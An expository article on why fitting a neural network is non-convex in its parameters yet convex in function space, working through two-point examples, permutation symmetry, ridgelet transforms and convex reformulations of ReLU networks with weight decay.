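# Why training a neural network's parameters has local minima when the same fit is convex in function space

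## What does it mean to train in parameter space or in function space?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until the function it computes agrees with a set of examples. The training loss measures the remaining disagreement. This loss is usually a convex function of the network's outputs, which means that it is roughly bowl-shaped and that downhill steps from any starting point lead towards the lowest value. But it is not a convex function of the parameters, and it can have local minima that are not global, where no small change to the parameters improves the fit although a better fit exists elsewhere.

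A network has the same loss whether we describe it by its parameters or by the function it computes, so it seems odd that only the parameter description has suboptimal local minima. Sonoda, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *The global optimum of shallow neural network is attained by ridgelet transform*, discuss this puzzle for networks with one hidden layer and call it "not a paradox, but simply a matter of parameterization". That is right, but it leaves much unexplained.

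### The network, the loss and gradient descent

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σ_j c_j · σ(w_j · x + b_j).

Each term of the sum is a hidden unit. Unit j multiplies the input x by its input weights w_j, adds a bias b_j and applies a fixed activation function σ. An output weight c_j then scales the result. A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Deeper networks feed the results of one layer of units into the next. The weights and biases together are the parameters θ, and the parameterisation is the map from θ to the function f.

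A two-point example is enough to test most of the ideas. The network is f(x) = Σ_j c_j · max(0, w_j · x), with no biases, and the target is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. Two hidden units can fit both points exactly. Input weights of 1 and −1, with both output weights equal to 1, give f(x) = |x|.

The residual r is a vector containing the prediction minus the target for each training input. The squared-error loss is ½‖r‖², half the sum of the squared entries. When all parameters are zero, the two-point network outputs 0 everywhere, so its residual is (−1, −1) and its loss is 1.

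Gradient descent lowers the loss by taking repeated small steps against its gradient. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and η is the step size. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a first-order expansion to show that such a step changes the loss by −η‖∇L(θ)‖², plus an error of order η². A small enough step therefore lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero.

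A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that lands on one stays there. It can be a global minimum, where the loss is as low as it can be anywhere, or a local minimum, where no nearby point has lower loss. A local minimum that is not global is a bad local minimum, which many papers call a "spurious local minimum". A critical point can also be a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so a small random disturbance is usually enough to get training moving again.

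### Why the loss is convex in the outputs

A function L is convex if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

L(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λL(u) + (1 − λ)L(v).

Geometrically, the straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. This rules out bad local minima. Suppose v has a lower loss than u. Then the inequality puts every point between them strictly below L(u), including points arbitrarily close to u, so u cannot be a local minimum. The inequality also makes any mixture of two minimisers a minimiser, so no ridge can separate them, and a convex function has either no minimiser, exactly one, or infinitely many.

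Squared error passes the test in one line of algebra. Fix a training input and let p and q be the residuals of two candidate outputs. The mixed output has residual λp + (1 − λ)q, and

λp² + (1 − λ)q² − (λp + (1 − λ)q)² = λ(1 − λ)(p − q)² ≥ 0.

Adding up such inequalities over the training inputs, and halving, gives the inequality for the whole loss.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is convex as well. A classifier outputs a score z_k for each class, exponentials turn the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. This equals −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is a linear term plus a well-known convex function. Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, instead write the loss in terms of the predicted probabilities, as −Σ_j y_j log ŷ_j, which is convex because −log is. Unlike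 squared error, cross-entropy has no minimiser among finite scores when each example has a single correct label. It only approaches zero as the correct score pulls ahead of the others.

This algebra does not depend on how the network computes its outputs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives the argument for two arbitrary networks and any convex loss, so the conclusion holds for any number of layers.

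### Why the loss is not convex in the parameters

Training chains two maps together. The parameters determine a function, and the function determines a loss:

parameters θ → function f → loss.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, base their analysis on this composition and observe that the outer map, from function to loss, is almost always convex while the composition is not. Marchetti and colleagues compare minimising the loss over parameters with minimising it over the functions that the architecture can compute. Both problems have the same lowest value. Parameter space is an ordinary flat space in which gradient descent can run, but the problem over functions is often easier to analyse. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction from the perspective of numerical analysis and warns that the derivative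 with respect to the parameters can be zero where the derivative with respect to the function is not.

A loss that is convex in the model's outputs is also convex in its parameters if the outputs depend linearly on the parameters. For example, the least-squares loss for fitting θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² is convex in θ because each output is linear in θ, even though the fitted curve is nonlinear in x.

The smallest network-like model in which convexity fails is f(x) = a·b·x, with one input weight a, one output weight b and no activation function. If the target is a line of slope 1 and the only training example is at x = 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². This loss is 0 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If it were convex, it would be at most 0 at their midpoint (0, 0), but it is ½ there.

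We can also describe the same model by its slope s = ab. The loss is then ½(s − 1)², a parabola with one minimum. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have slope 1, so they give the same function, and averaging that function with itself leaves it unchanged. But averaging the parameters gives (0, 0), which has slope 0. **Averaging two sets of parameters is not the same as averaging the two functions they produce**, and the convexity inequality for outputs applies only to averaging functions.

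The midpoint is also a critical point, because the partial derivatives of the loss, (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a, both vanish at the origin. Along the line a = b = t the loss is ½(t² − 1)², which falls as t moves away from 0. Along a = −b = t it is ½(t² + 1)², which rises, so the origin is a saddle. Gradient descent with small steps converges to it only from starting points exactly on the line a = −b. Every other critical point has ab = 1 and loss 0, so this model has no bad local minima. Losing convexity removes the guarantee against bad local minima but does not imply that any exist.

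Sonoda and colleagues attribute the non-convexity to the hidden parameters, because these are inside the nonlinear activation function while the output weights are outside it. The output weights alone certainly don't cause it. When the hidden parameters are fixed, the outputs are linear in the output weights, so the loss is convex in them. But the slope example has no nonlinear activation, and its loss is still non-convex because the model multiplies the two weights. The loss is convex in a with b fixed and in b with a fixed, but not in both together. A network with a nonlinear activation has both sources of non-convexity.

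Larger networks can have far more than two copies of each minimum, because their hidden units have no natural order. The output is a sum over units, so swapping two units together with all their weights gives a different θ but the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey this and related symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, and describe the discrete ones as replicating each minimum across parameter space. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) show in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* that a network with n units in each of d − 1 hidden layers has (n!)^(d−1) equivalent arrangements, provided that no two units in a layer are identical. For one hidden layer of ten units, that is 3,628,800 arrangements.

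In the two-point example, input weights (1, −1) and their swapped copy (−1, 1) both give loss 0 when the output weights are (1, 1). The midpoint of these two solutions has input weights (0, 0), so the network outputs 0 everywhere and has loss 1.

The argument extends to any number of hidden units. Averaging the parameters of all n! reorderings of a one-hidden-layer network gives every hidden unit the same weights, so the layer acts as a single unit with a larger output weight. If the loss were convex in the parameters, this averaged network would fit at least as well as the original. A single hidden unit could then always match the fit of n units, which is false for any task that needs more than one.

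Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, report the same effect in trained networks: the straight line between two reordered versions of one network tends to cross a region of high loss. They also describe a recent conjecture that reordering is the only source of non-convexity, meaning that trained networks, once suitably reordered, have essentially no such region between them. This may be true of the networks that training finds, but it cannot be true of the loss as a whole, because the slope example is non-convex even though it has only one hidden unit and so nothing to reorder.

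The copies are harmless because each is as good as the original and training needs to reach only one. Brea and colleagues show that the smooth paths they construct between copies must pass through saddles. Swap symmetry thus explains why the landscape has so many separate minima and saddles, but not why some minima have a higher loss than others.

### Three things that "function space" can mean

Papers on this subject use "function space" for at least three different objects, and whether the problem is convex in function space depends on which one the writer means.

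**Outputs on the training inputs.** With m training inputs and one output each, a network's predictions form a list of m numbers, which is a point in m-dimensional space. In the two-point example this space is a plane, with f(1) on one axis and f(−1) on the other. Every list of m numbers is allowed, so the space is convex, and the algebra above shows that the loss is convex on it. Squared error is minimized by setting the outputs equal to the targets. This description doesn't cover inputs outside the training set or whether a network of a given size can produce the chosen outputs.

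**Coefficient functions over hidden units.** A network can be described by a function γ(w, b) that assigns a weight to every possible hidden unit. The network's output is the integral of all units, each multiplied by its weight. An ordinary network, with its finite list of units, is the special case in which γ consists of a few isolated spikes. Sonoda and colleagues use this description because nothing adjustable remains inside the activation function, so the output is linear in γ and the squared error is convex in γ.

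The set of functions that a network with a fixed number of layers and units can represent, across all possible parameter values, is in general not convex. Trager and colleagues work with this set, and Marchetti and colleagues use its established name, "neuromanifold".

With only one hidden unit, the two-point network has a function set that is not convex. The unit outputs zero at x = −1 if its input weight is positive, and at x = 1 if the weight is negative, so the network can reach only outputs on the two axes of the plane. These include (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with loss ½. Their midpoint, (½, ½), has a lower loss of ¼, consistent with the convexity of the loss, but no setting of one unit produces it. With a second unit, the network can reach the whole plane, so in this example, which has no biases, the function set is convex for two or more units.

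If a network has biases and uses one of the usual activation functions, adding units never makes the set of functions it can represent convex. In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove that the function set of a fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer can be convex only if the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are not. The proof assumes a mild smoothness condition that all common activation functions meet.

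Rescaling a network's last layer multiplies its function by a constant, so the set of functions the network can represent contains every multiple of its members. If the set were also convex, it would contain the sum of any two members f and g, because f + g is twice their average, and so it would be a linear space. A network with P parameters can fill a linear space of at most P dimensions. But shifting the network's input also gives a function in the set, and if the activation function is not a polynomial, the shifted copies span infinitely many dimensions, so the set cannot be convex.

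The gaps are not small either. Petersen and colleagues show that, for activation functions including the ReLU and the sigmoid, the set remains non-convex even after adding every function within a fixed distance r of it, however large r is. This is plausible because rescaling the functions turns any gap near the origin into a larger one further out.

The loss satisfies the convexity inequality for any two networks of one architecture, but their average is usually a function that the architecture cannot compute. For example, averaging two one-hidden-layer networks of n units each may require 2n units. The set of functions the architecture can compute is then not convex, and a convex loss restricted to a non-convex set can have bad local minima however the functions are parameterised. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* concludes that the difficulties disappear if one considers functions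 instead of parameters, because a convex function has no spurious minima. That conclusion applies when all functions are allowed, but may fail when they are restricted to those one architecture can compute. Trager and colleagues therefore distinguish critical points of the parameter loss that come from the function set from those that come only from the parameterisation.

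## In which formulation is the fit a convex problem?

Averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that needs more hidden units than either network has. One solution is to include every possible hidden unit from the start and train only the weight given to each. For networks with one hidden layer, this makes the fit a convex problem. With a suitable penalty, the convex problem has the same minimum value as the training problem for an ordinary network, if that network is wide enough.

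### Giving every hidden unit a coefficient

Sonoda and colleagues write the network as an integral over hidden units:

S[γ](x) = ∫ γ(a, b) σ(a · x − b) dλ(a, b).

The pair (a, b) ranges over all possible input weights and biases, and the minus sign in front of b is only a convention. The coefficient function γ replaces the output weights. The base measure λ determines how much each region of hidden-unit space counts in the integral. S maps a coefficient function to the function the network computes.

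The hidden weights are now only labels, like the index j in a sum, so S is linear. If we move from γ a distance t in the direction h, the squared error for a target f becomes

‖S[γ + th] − f‖² = ‖S[γ] − f‖² + 2t⟨S[γ] − f, S[h]⟩ + t²‖S[h]‖².

Along every line in a direction h, the loss is an upward parabola, or constant if S[h] = 0, so it is convex in γ. Other convex losses are also convex in γ, again because S is linear.

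In the two-point example, let the input weight w range evenly over the interval from −1 to 1. The two outputs are then

f(1) = ∫₀¹ γ(w) w dw and f(−1) = ∫₋₁⁰ γ(w) |w| dw.

The coefficient functions γ(w) = 2 and γ(w) = 3|w| both give f(x) = |x|, the same function as the network with two units. This function makes both outputs equal to 1 and fits the data exactly. The fit is now a convex problem, but it has infinitely many solutions because S maps some nonzero coefficient functions, such as 3|w| − 2, to zero.

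### The ridgelet transform

Sonoda and colleagues single out one solution by adding a penalty β‖γ‖², where β > 0 and ‖γ‖² is the integral of γ² with respect to λ. The problem is then a ridge regression with infinitely many features, and completing the square gives its unique minimiser:

γ* = (β + S*S)⁻¹ S*f.

The operator S* correlates the target f with each hidden unit, so S*[f](a, b) is the average of f(x) σ(a · x − b) over the inputs. S*S is built from the average product of each pair of hidden units, which measures how much they overlap. The inverse corrects for this overlap, because otherwise similar units would count the same part of the target several times.

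For the two data points, using sums instead of averages, S*y is the function |w|, and S*S multiplies this function by 1/3, so the minimiser is γ*(w) = 3|w|/(1 + 3β). The minimiser approaches 3|w|, whose squared norm is 6, as β shrinks to zero, rather than the constant 2, whose squared norm is 8.

Sonoda and colleagues relate this formula to the ridgelet transform, which Murata and Candès developed independently in the 1990s. The transform is

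R[f](a, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ(a · x − b) dx

for a fixed function ρ. If ρ satisfies a condition that matches it to the activation function, then S[R[f]] = f. The transform thus gives output weights for a target directly, without any training. Infinitely many choices of ρ work for the same σ.

Their theorem states that γ* has this form for a particular ρ*, which depends on β, the base measure and the distribution of the inputs. This ρ* need not be a function of a · x − b alone, so the transform is a generalised ridgelet transform. They also make the stronger claim that, for the classic transform with λ and the inputs spread evenly over all of space, dividing any matching ρ by 1 + β gives the minimiser. The paper only sketches a proof, and the claim cannot hold as stated, because many functions ρ match but the minimiser is unique. Substituting ρ/(1 + β) into their equation for ρ* shows that the claim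 holds only when ρ = σ.

The experiment that motivated the theorem compares trained weights with a ridgelet transform. Sonoda and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of ten one-dimensional datasets, including sine waves, Gaussian bumps and a square wave. The networks trained on a noisy sine wave had ten tanh units each. The researchers plotted all 10,000 of these units by input weight and bias, coloured by output weight, beside a ridgelet transform of the same data, computed by numerical integration. Both plots show a ten-pointed star.

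The resemblance is striking, but it was judged only by eye. The number of units was adjusted to each dataset, and units with extremely large or small output weights were dropped from the plots. The training loss had no penalty, and the transform used one ρ out of infinitely many, so the experiment does not test the formula for γ*.

Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2020) later derived a more explicit result for periodic activation functions, with ρ = σ, in *Ridge Regression with Over-Parametrized Two-Layer Networks Converge to Ridgelet Spectrum*. As the allowed range of input weights grows, the minimiser approaches R[pf/(β + p)], where p is the density of the inputs. The factor p/(β + p) is close to 1 where p is much larger than β, so the target hardly changes there, but it shrinks the fit towards zero where data are scarce.

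They also proved that the output weights of finite networks converge to this solution as first the number of units and then the number of examples go to infinity. The proof assumes that the hidden weights spread out evenly over their range. Hidden weights drawn at random and never trained also do this, so the theorem does not show that training puts hidden units in good places. In the accompanying experiment, training hardly moved the hidden weights from their initial values. The match with the ridgelet transform therefore comes mainly from the output weights, and fitting those is a convex problem even in an ordinary network.

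*A unified Fourier slice method to derive ridgelet transform* (2024) extends the transform to other architectures with one hidden layer. It also states that, by the convergence theorem, the parameters at local minima approximate a ridgelet transform. This claim is too broad, because a local minimum whose hidden units cluster together does not meet the theorem's assumption. The newest extension, *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* (2026), covers infinite-dimensional inputs.

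### Why this version leaves out ordinary networks

An ordinary network puts all its weight on a few isolated hidden units, which the penalty ‖γ‖² does not allow when λ is spread out. For example, a block of width ε and height 1/ε next to w = 1 approximates a single unit with input weight 1 and output weight 1. Its squared norm is ε · (1/ε)² = 1/ε, which goes to infinity as the block narrows. The limit is a point mass, which is not a square-integrable function. Sonoda and colleagues therefore describe their embedding of finite networks as "a slight abuse of notation".

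We can avoid the problem by letting λ consist of point masses at the hidden units of one network. Then γ is a finite list of output weights and the theorem applies. But this fixes the hidden weights, and the loss was already convex in the output weights alone. So the squared penalty covers smooth mixtures of infinitely many units and finite networks with fixed hidden weights, but not the finite networks people train, whose hidden weights also change.

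Bach (2017) shows in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* that the functions with a finite squared penalty form a space that standard kernel methods can handle and that random sampling of hidden units approximates well. But this space generally excludes a single ReLU unit, the simplest network, which is partly why the convex problem is tractable.

### Measures and weight decay

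The remedy is to penalise the absolute size of the coefficients instead of their square. The block of width ε and height 1/ε has an absolute integral of 1 however narrow it is, so the penalty stays finite when it turns into a single unit. To include the limit, we replace the coefficient function by a signed measure μ, which can put positive or negative weight on single points as well as on regions:

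f(x) = ∫ σ(w · x) dμ(w).

We treat a bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The penalty is β times the total variation of μ, which is its total weight ignoring signs. For a finite network, the total variation is Σ|c_j|. The output is linear in μ and the total variation is convex, so the problem is convex, and this time its domain includes every finite network.

Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues introduced this approach in *Convex Neural Networks* (2005). They imagined a network that contains every possible hidden unit and penalized the absolute values of its output weights. Bach later developed the version with measures.

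For ReLU networks the penalty is not as exotic as it looks. Training commonly uses weight decay, which adds (β/2) Σ(c_j² + ‖w_j‖²) to the loss. Since (|c| − ‖w‖)² cannot be negative,

½(c² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |c| · ‖w‖,

with equality exactly when |c| = ‖w‖. Multiplying the input weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves its function unchanged. It also leaves |c| · ‖w‖ unchanged. We can therefore always balance a unit with nonzero weights so that equality holds, and the cheapest way to build it costs β|c| · ‖w‖.

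Each unit can be written as α · max(0, u · x), where u = w/‖w‖ has length 1 and α = c‖w‖. Once the units are balanced, the weight-decay penalty on each unit is β|α|, so weight decay on both layers of a ReLU network is the same as a total-variation penalty on a measure over directions u.

In one dimension there are only two directions, 1 and −1, so in the two-point example the measure reduces to two numbers, α₊ and α₋. The penalised loss is

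½(α₊ − 1)² + ½(α₋ − 1)² + β(|α₊| + |α₋|).

For β below 1, the minimum is at α₊ = α₋ = 1 − β and its value is 2β − β², which is 0.19 when β = 0.1. A network with two units can reach this value, but a network with one unit can fit only one of the two points and gets no lower than 0.595.

### Why finitely many units suffice

The two-point problem needed only two units, and in general n training inputs need at most n. Each hidden unit produces a list of n outputs, one per input. If a network has more than n units, these lists are linearly dependent, so we can change the coefficients together without changing any of the n predictions. As long as no coefficient changes sign, the penalty Σ|α_j| changes at a constant rate, and we choose the direction in which it does not rise. Some coefficient must then shrink, because otherwise the penalty would rise, and we continue until one coefficient reaches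 zero. This removes a unit without changing the predictions or raising the penalty, and we can repeat the step until at most n units remain.

For measures spread over infinitely many units, Bach uses Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets to show that some optimal measure has at most n units. Bengio and colleagues obtained a bound of n + 1 for the hinge loss, a common classification loss. Neither argument provides a way to identify these units in advance.

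The convex problem and the ordinary one can have the same minimum value. Every network is a measure, so the convex problem's minimum is no higher than any network's. Some optimal measure is also a network with at most n units. Let m* be the smallest number of units in an optimal measure. A ReLU network with weight decay has the same minimum as the convex problem if it has at least m* units, and a higher minimum if it has fewer.

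The squared penalty does not have this property, since its solution in the two-point example, 3|w|/(1 + 3β), uses every hidden unit except the one with w = 0.

### Sharing a minimum does not mean that training reaches it

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) trained ReLU networks on five one-dimensional data points using stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of the data. They tried widths of 8, 15 and 50, with ten random starts for each. At width 8, runs got stuck above the optimum, and more runs reached it as the width grew. Width 8 was already enough for an optimal solution to exist, because with five data points the network's training problem and its convex formulation have the same minimum at six units or fewer. Pilanci and Ergen call the places where the runs stopped local minima, but the loss curves alone cannot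 show this, because a saddle or a flat region could also stall training.

Bengio and colleagues observe that moving a hidden weight from v to v′ during training corresponds, in the convex problem, to setting the coefficient at v to zero and giving its old value, c, to v′. This changes the coefficients by 2|c| in total variation, however close together v and v′ are. Ordinary training can make these swaps and adjust the coefficients of existing units. The convex problem also allows a new unit to grow from zero anywhere, so a network can get stuck at a point where the objective could still be reduced in the convex problem.

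### An exact finite program for ReLU networks

The measure formulation still has infinitely many possible units. Pilanci and Ergen reduce it to a finite convex program by grouping ReLU units according to the training inputs on which they are active. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. A unit with input weights u has an activation pattern, a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the n training inputs x satisfy u · x ≥ 0. If D is the diagonal matrix with this list on its diagonal, the unit's outputs on the training data are DXu, which is linear in u as long as the pattern stays the same.

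There are only finitely many patterns, D₁, …, D_P. For each one the program has two vectors, v_i for units with positive output weights and v′_i for units with negative ones:

minimise ½‖Σ_i D_i X(v_i − v′_i) − y‖² + β Σ_i (‖v_i‖ + ‖v′_i‖),

subject to (2D_i − I)Xv_i ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)Xv′_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Linear inequality constraints ensure that each vector produces the pattern it belongs to, and the objective is convex. The penalty sums the vectors' lengths rather than their squared lengths, which tends to set whole vectors to zero and leave few active units.

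Pilanci and Ergen prove that this program has the same optimal value as the ReLU network with weight decay, provided the network has at least m* hidden units. The network's weights can be read from the solution. Each nonzero v_i gives a hidden unit with input weights v_i/√‖v_i‖ and output weight √‖v_i‖, and each nonzero v′_i gives a unit in the same way but with a negative output weight.

In the two-point example, the useful patterns are "active at 1 only" and "active at −1 only". The constraints require v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0. For β < 1, the solution is v₁ = 1 − β and v₂ = −(1 − β), with both v′ equal to zero. The two resulting units sum to (1 − β)|x|, as in the measure formulation.

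### What convexity costs

A convex problem can still be hard to solve. In the measure formulation, the difficulty is to find out whether any unused unit would help. Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th prediction. For a network whose existing coefficients are already optimal, no new ReLU unit lowers the objective if

|Σ_i g_i max(0, u · x_i)| ≤ β for every direction u.

Bengio and colleagues show that a test of this kind certifies a global optimum without checking every hidden unit. But the test requires finding the largest value of the left-hand side over all u. Maximizing a function is a convex problem only if the function is concave (the negative of a convex function), and the left-hand side is not concave in u. Bach reports that finding this maximum is NP-hard for ReLU units, as is approximating it within a constant factor. (NP-hard problems have no known algorithm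 whose running time is polynomial in the size of the input.) This maximization is also the bottleneck for algorithms that add units one at a time.

For units that output only a sign, Bengio and colleagues give an exact search that takes about n³ steps with two-dimensional inputs, and they cite a method for d dimensions that takes about nᵈ log n. Approximate searches did not always work, even on a toy dataset. They came close to the global optimum on that dataset when combined with ordinary gradient descent on the hidden weights, which brings back the non-convex problem.

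Pilanci and Ergen's program replaces the search by a list of all activation patterns. The length of the list depends mainly on the rank r of the data, the number of independent directions among the inputs:

P ≤ 2 Σ_{k=0}^{r−1} C(n − 1, k),

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. With 100 training inputs, the bound is 200 for rank 2 and 9,902 for rank 3, but about 3.8 trillion for rank 10. The program has 2dP variables for d-dimensional inputs, and standard solvers take time proportional to at most d³r³(n/r)³ʳ. For fixed rank this is polynomial in the number of examples, whereas the best earlier exact method took time exponential in the number of hidden units. The exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP, according to a hardness result that they cite, and this is so even for a network with two hidden units.

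In practice, one can use only a sample of the patterns. The smaller program is still convex, but its optimum may be worse than the full program's. Pilanci and Ergen tried this on 106 CIFAR-10 images, with 100-dimensional inputs and networks of 12 units. One sampled program reached a lower training objective than stochastic gradient descent did in ten runs. However, its patterns included those of the network that gradient descent had already trained, so the two results were not independent.

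Later work has tried to shorten the list of patterns or avoid needing one. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of possible patterns. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses lifting, which treats products of the original variables as new variables. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses the convex form of the two-layer network as the basis of a method for preference fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to people's choices between answers.

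Of the two penalties, only the squared one gives a problem that is both convex and routinely solvable. For total variation, there are "no known convex optimization algorithms in polynomial time", according to Bach's lecture slides from the International Congress of Mathematicians (*Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks*, 2022).

### More than one hidden layer

All these constructions rely on the output being linear in the coefficients, which is no longer true with a second hidden layer. If the first layer has coefficient function γ₁ and the second has γ₂, then even after integrating over hidden units, the output is linear in γ₂ but not in γ₁, because γ₁ is inside the second layer's activation function.

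Bengio and colleagues point out that their result also covers deeper networks if we treat a whole subnetwork as one hidden unit. The output is then a weighted sum of subnetworks, and the loss is convex in those weights. But each subnetwork has its own first layer, so the convex problem describes a different architecture from an ordinary deep network, where all the second-layer units share the same first layer.

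Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, derive an exact finite program for such parallel ReLU networks with three layers of weights. The program has 4dm₁P₁P₂ variables, where m₁ is the number of first-layer units in each subnetwork and P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of patterns in the two hidden layers. For 100 inputs of rank 3 in three dimensions (d = 3) and m₁ = 10, it has about 12 billion variables if both layers have 9,902 patterns.

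Ordinary weight decay also loses its convex form when a chain has three weights instead of two. For two weights whose product is p, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squares is |p|, which is a convex function of p. For three weights it is (3/2)|p|^(2/3), reached when all three have equal magnitude. This penalty is not convex. It rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so one chain with product p has a smaller penalty than two chains with product p/2 each.

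Training a deep linear network, which has no activation function, can be written exactly as a convex problem at any depth. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (Prakhya and Yurtsever, 2026) does this with a linear objective and a single convex cone constraint, where all the difficulty lies. The number of variables depends only on the input and output dimensions. However, optimising over such cones is hard in general, and reduced-rank regression, a classical method, already solves this particular problem directly. Prakhya and Yurtsever therefore regard the value of their reformulation as mainly structural.

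Even an exact solution of the convex program may be a function that the network cannot compute. Suppose a linear network has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, and the target is to copy both inputs. The network can copy the first input and output zero for the second, or the other way round, and both solutions are optimal. The convex program also allows their average, which halves both inputs, but the network cannot compute it because it has only one hidden unit.

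## How is the parameter gradient computed from the functional gradient?

Each step of gradient descent uses the parameter gradient. By the chain rule, this is the product of the functional gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the function, and the derivative of the function with respect to the parameters. The loss is convex in the function, so the non-convexity in training comes from the second factor, which depends on the parameterisation.

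We can describe the function by its outputs on the training inputs, by a coefficient function, or by a finite list of hidden units. The chain rule looks different in each case but gives the same gradient.

### On the training inputs

Let f be the vector of predictions on the n training inputs and y the vector of targets. For the loss ½‖f − y‖², the derivative with respect to the i-th prediction is r_i = f_i − y_i, so the functional gradient is the residual r. A small change in the parameter θ_k changes the i-th prediction at the rate ∂f_i/∂θ_k, and therefore

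∂L/∂θ_k = Σ_i r_i · ∂f_i/∂θ_k.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of these derivatives, with one row for each prediction and one column for each parameter. In matrix form the chain rule is

∇L(θ) = Jᵀr.

*Convergence beyond the over-parameterized regime using Rayleigh quotients* (Robin, Scaman and Lelarge, 2022) describes training this way for any differentiable loss, replacing r with the gradient of that loss. For cross-entropy, this gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

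Column k of J is the direction in which the predictions move when θ_k increases. The linear combinations of the columns make up the tangent space, the set of changes in the predictions that small parameter changes can produce, to first order. *Growing Tiny Networks* (Verbockhaven, Rudkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) defines the tangent space the same way for whole functions instead of lists of predictions. Each entry of Jᵀr is the inner product of r with one column, so any part of r perpendicular to the tangent space contributes nothing to the parameter gradient.

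Training software uses backpropagation to compute the parameter gradient without writing J out in full. Backpropagation starts from the functional gradient at the output and works backwards through the layers. As Verbockhaven and colleagues describe, it finds the derivative of the loss with respect to the input of every unit, and from this the derivatives with respect to each layer's weights. With one hidden layer, it multiplies the residual r_i by the output weight c_j, then by the slope of the activation function at w_j · x_i, and finally by the input x_i. Summing these products over the training inputs gives ∂L/∂w_j.

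### The two-point example

Give the two-point network two hidden units with input weights w = (1, −0.5) and output weights c = (0.5, 0.4). The first unit is active only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. The outputs are

f(1) = 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 and f(−1) = 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2.

Both targets are 1, so r = (−0.5, −0.8) and the loss is ½(0.25 + 0.64) = 0.445. Near this point f(1) = c₁w₁ and f(−1) = −c₂w₂, which gives the Jacobian:

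| | c₁ | w₁ | c₂ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| f(−1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Multiplying each column by r gives the parameter gradient (−0.5, −0.25, −0.4, 0.32), in the order c₁, w₁, c₂, w₂. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, which raises both output weights and moves both input weights away from zero. All four changes bring the outputs closer to 1. The tangent space is the whole plane here because the columns include both coordinate directions.

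Differentiating Jᵀr once more shows where convexity is lost. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

JᵀJ + Σ_i r_i ∇²f_i,

where ∇²f_i contains the second derivatives of the i-th prediction with respect to the parameters. The term JᵀJ never gives negative curvature. The other term can, but it vanishes if the predictions are linear in the parameters or if the fit is exact. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, split the second derivatives with respect to one unit's input weights in this way and call the second term the "inner Hessian".

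In the two-point example, the prediction at x = −1 is 0.2 + 0.9t + t² along the line c₂ = 0.4 + t, w₂ = −0.5 − t. The second derivative of the loss at t = 0 is 0.9² + 2 · (−0.8) = −0.79, so the loss curves downwards there, even though it is an upward-opening parabola as a function of the prediction.

### Over coefficient functions

The linear map S turns a coefficient function γ into the function that the network computes, and biases again count as weights of a constant input. If we change γ by a small amount th, the predictions change by tS[h], so the loss changes at the rate

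Σ_i r_i S[h](x_i) = ∫ h(w) · (Σ_i r_i σ(w · x_i)) dλ(w).

The sum in parentheses does not depend on h. It is the functional gradient with respect to γ, and we call it G:

G(w) = Σ_i r_i σ(w · x_i).

If the loss is an average over the training inputs instead of a sum, G is an average too. In the notation of the ridgelet formula, G = S*r.

G(w) is also called the first variation, because it is the rate at which the loss changes when we add an infinitesimal hidden unit with input weights w. In the two-point example, G(w) is −0.5w for positive w and −0.8|w| for negative w. A new unit with input weight −1 and output weight 0.01 should therefore lower the loss by about 0.008, and the exact reduction is 0.00795.

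If the coefficient function γ_θ depends on parameters θ, the chain rule becomes an inner product, as Sonoda and colleagues state:

∂L/∂θ = ⟨∇_γ L, ∂γ_θ/∂θ⟩ = ∫ G(w) · ∂γ_θ(w)/∂θ dλ(w).

Their squared error is an average without the factor ½, which only rescales G. They describe the formula as a change of coordinates from γ to θ.

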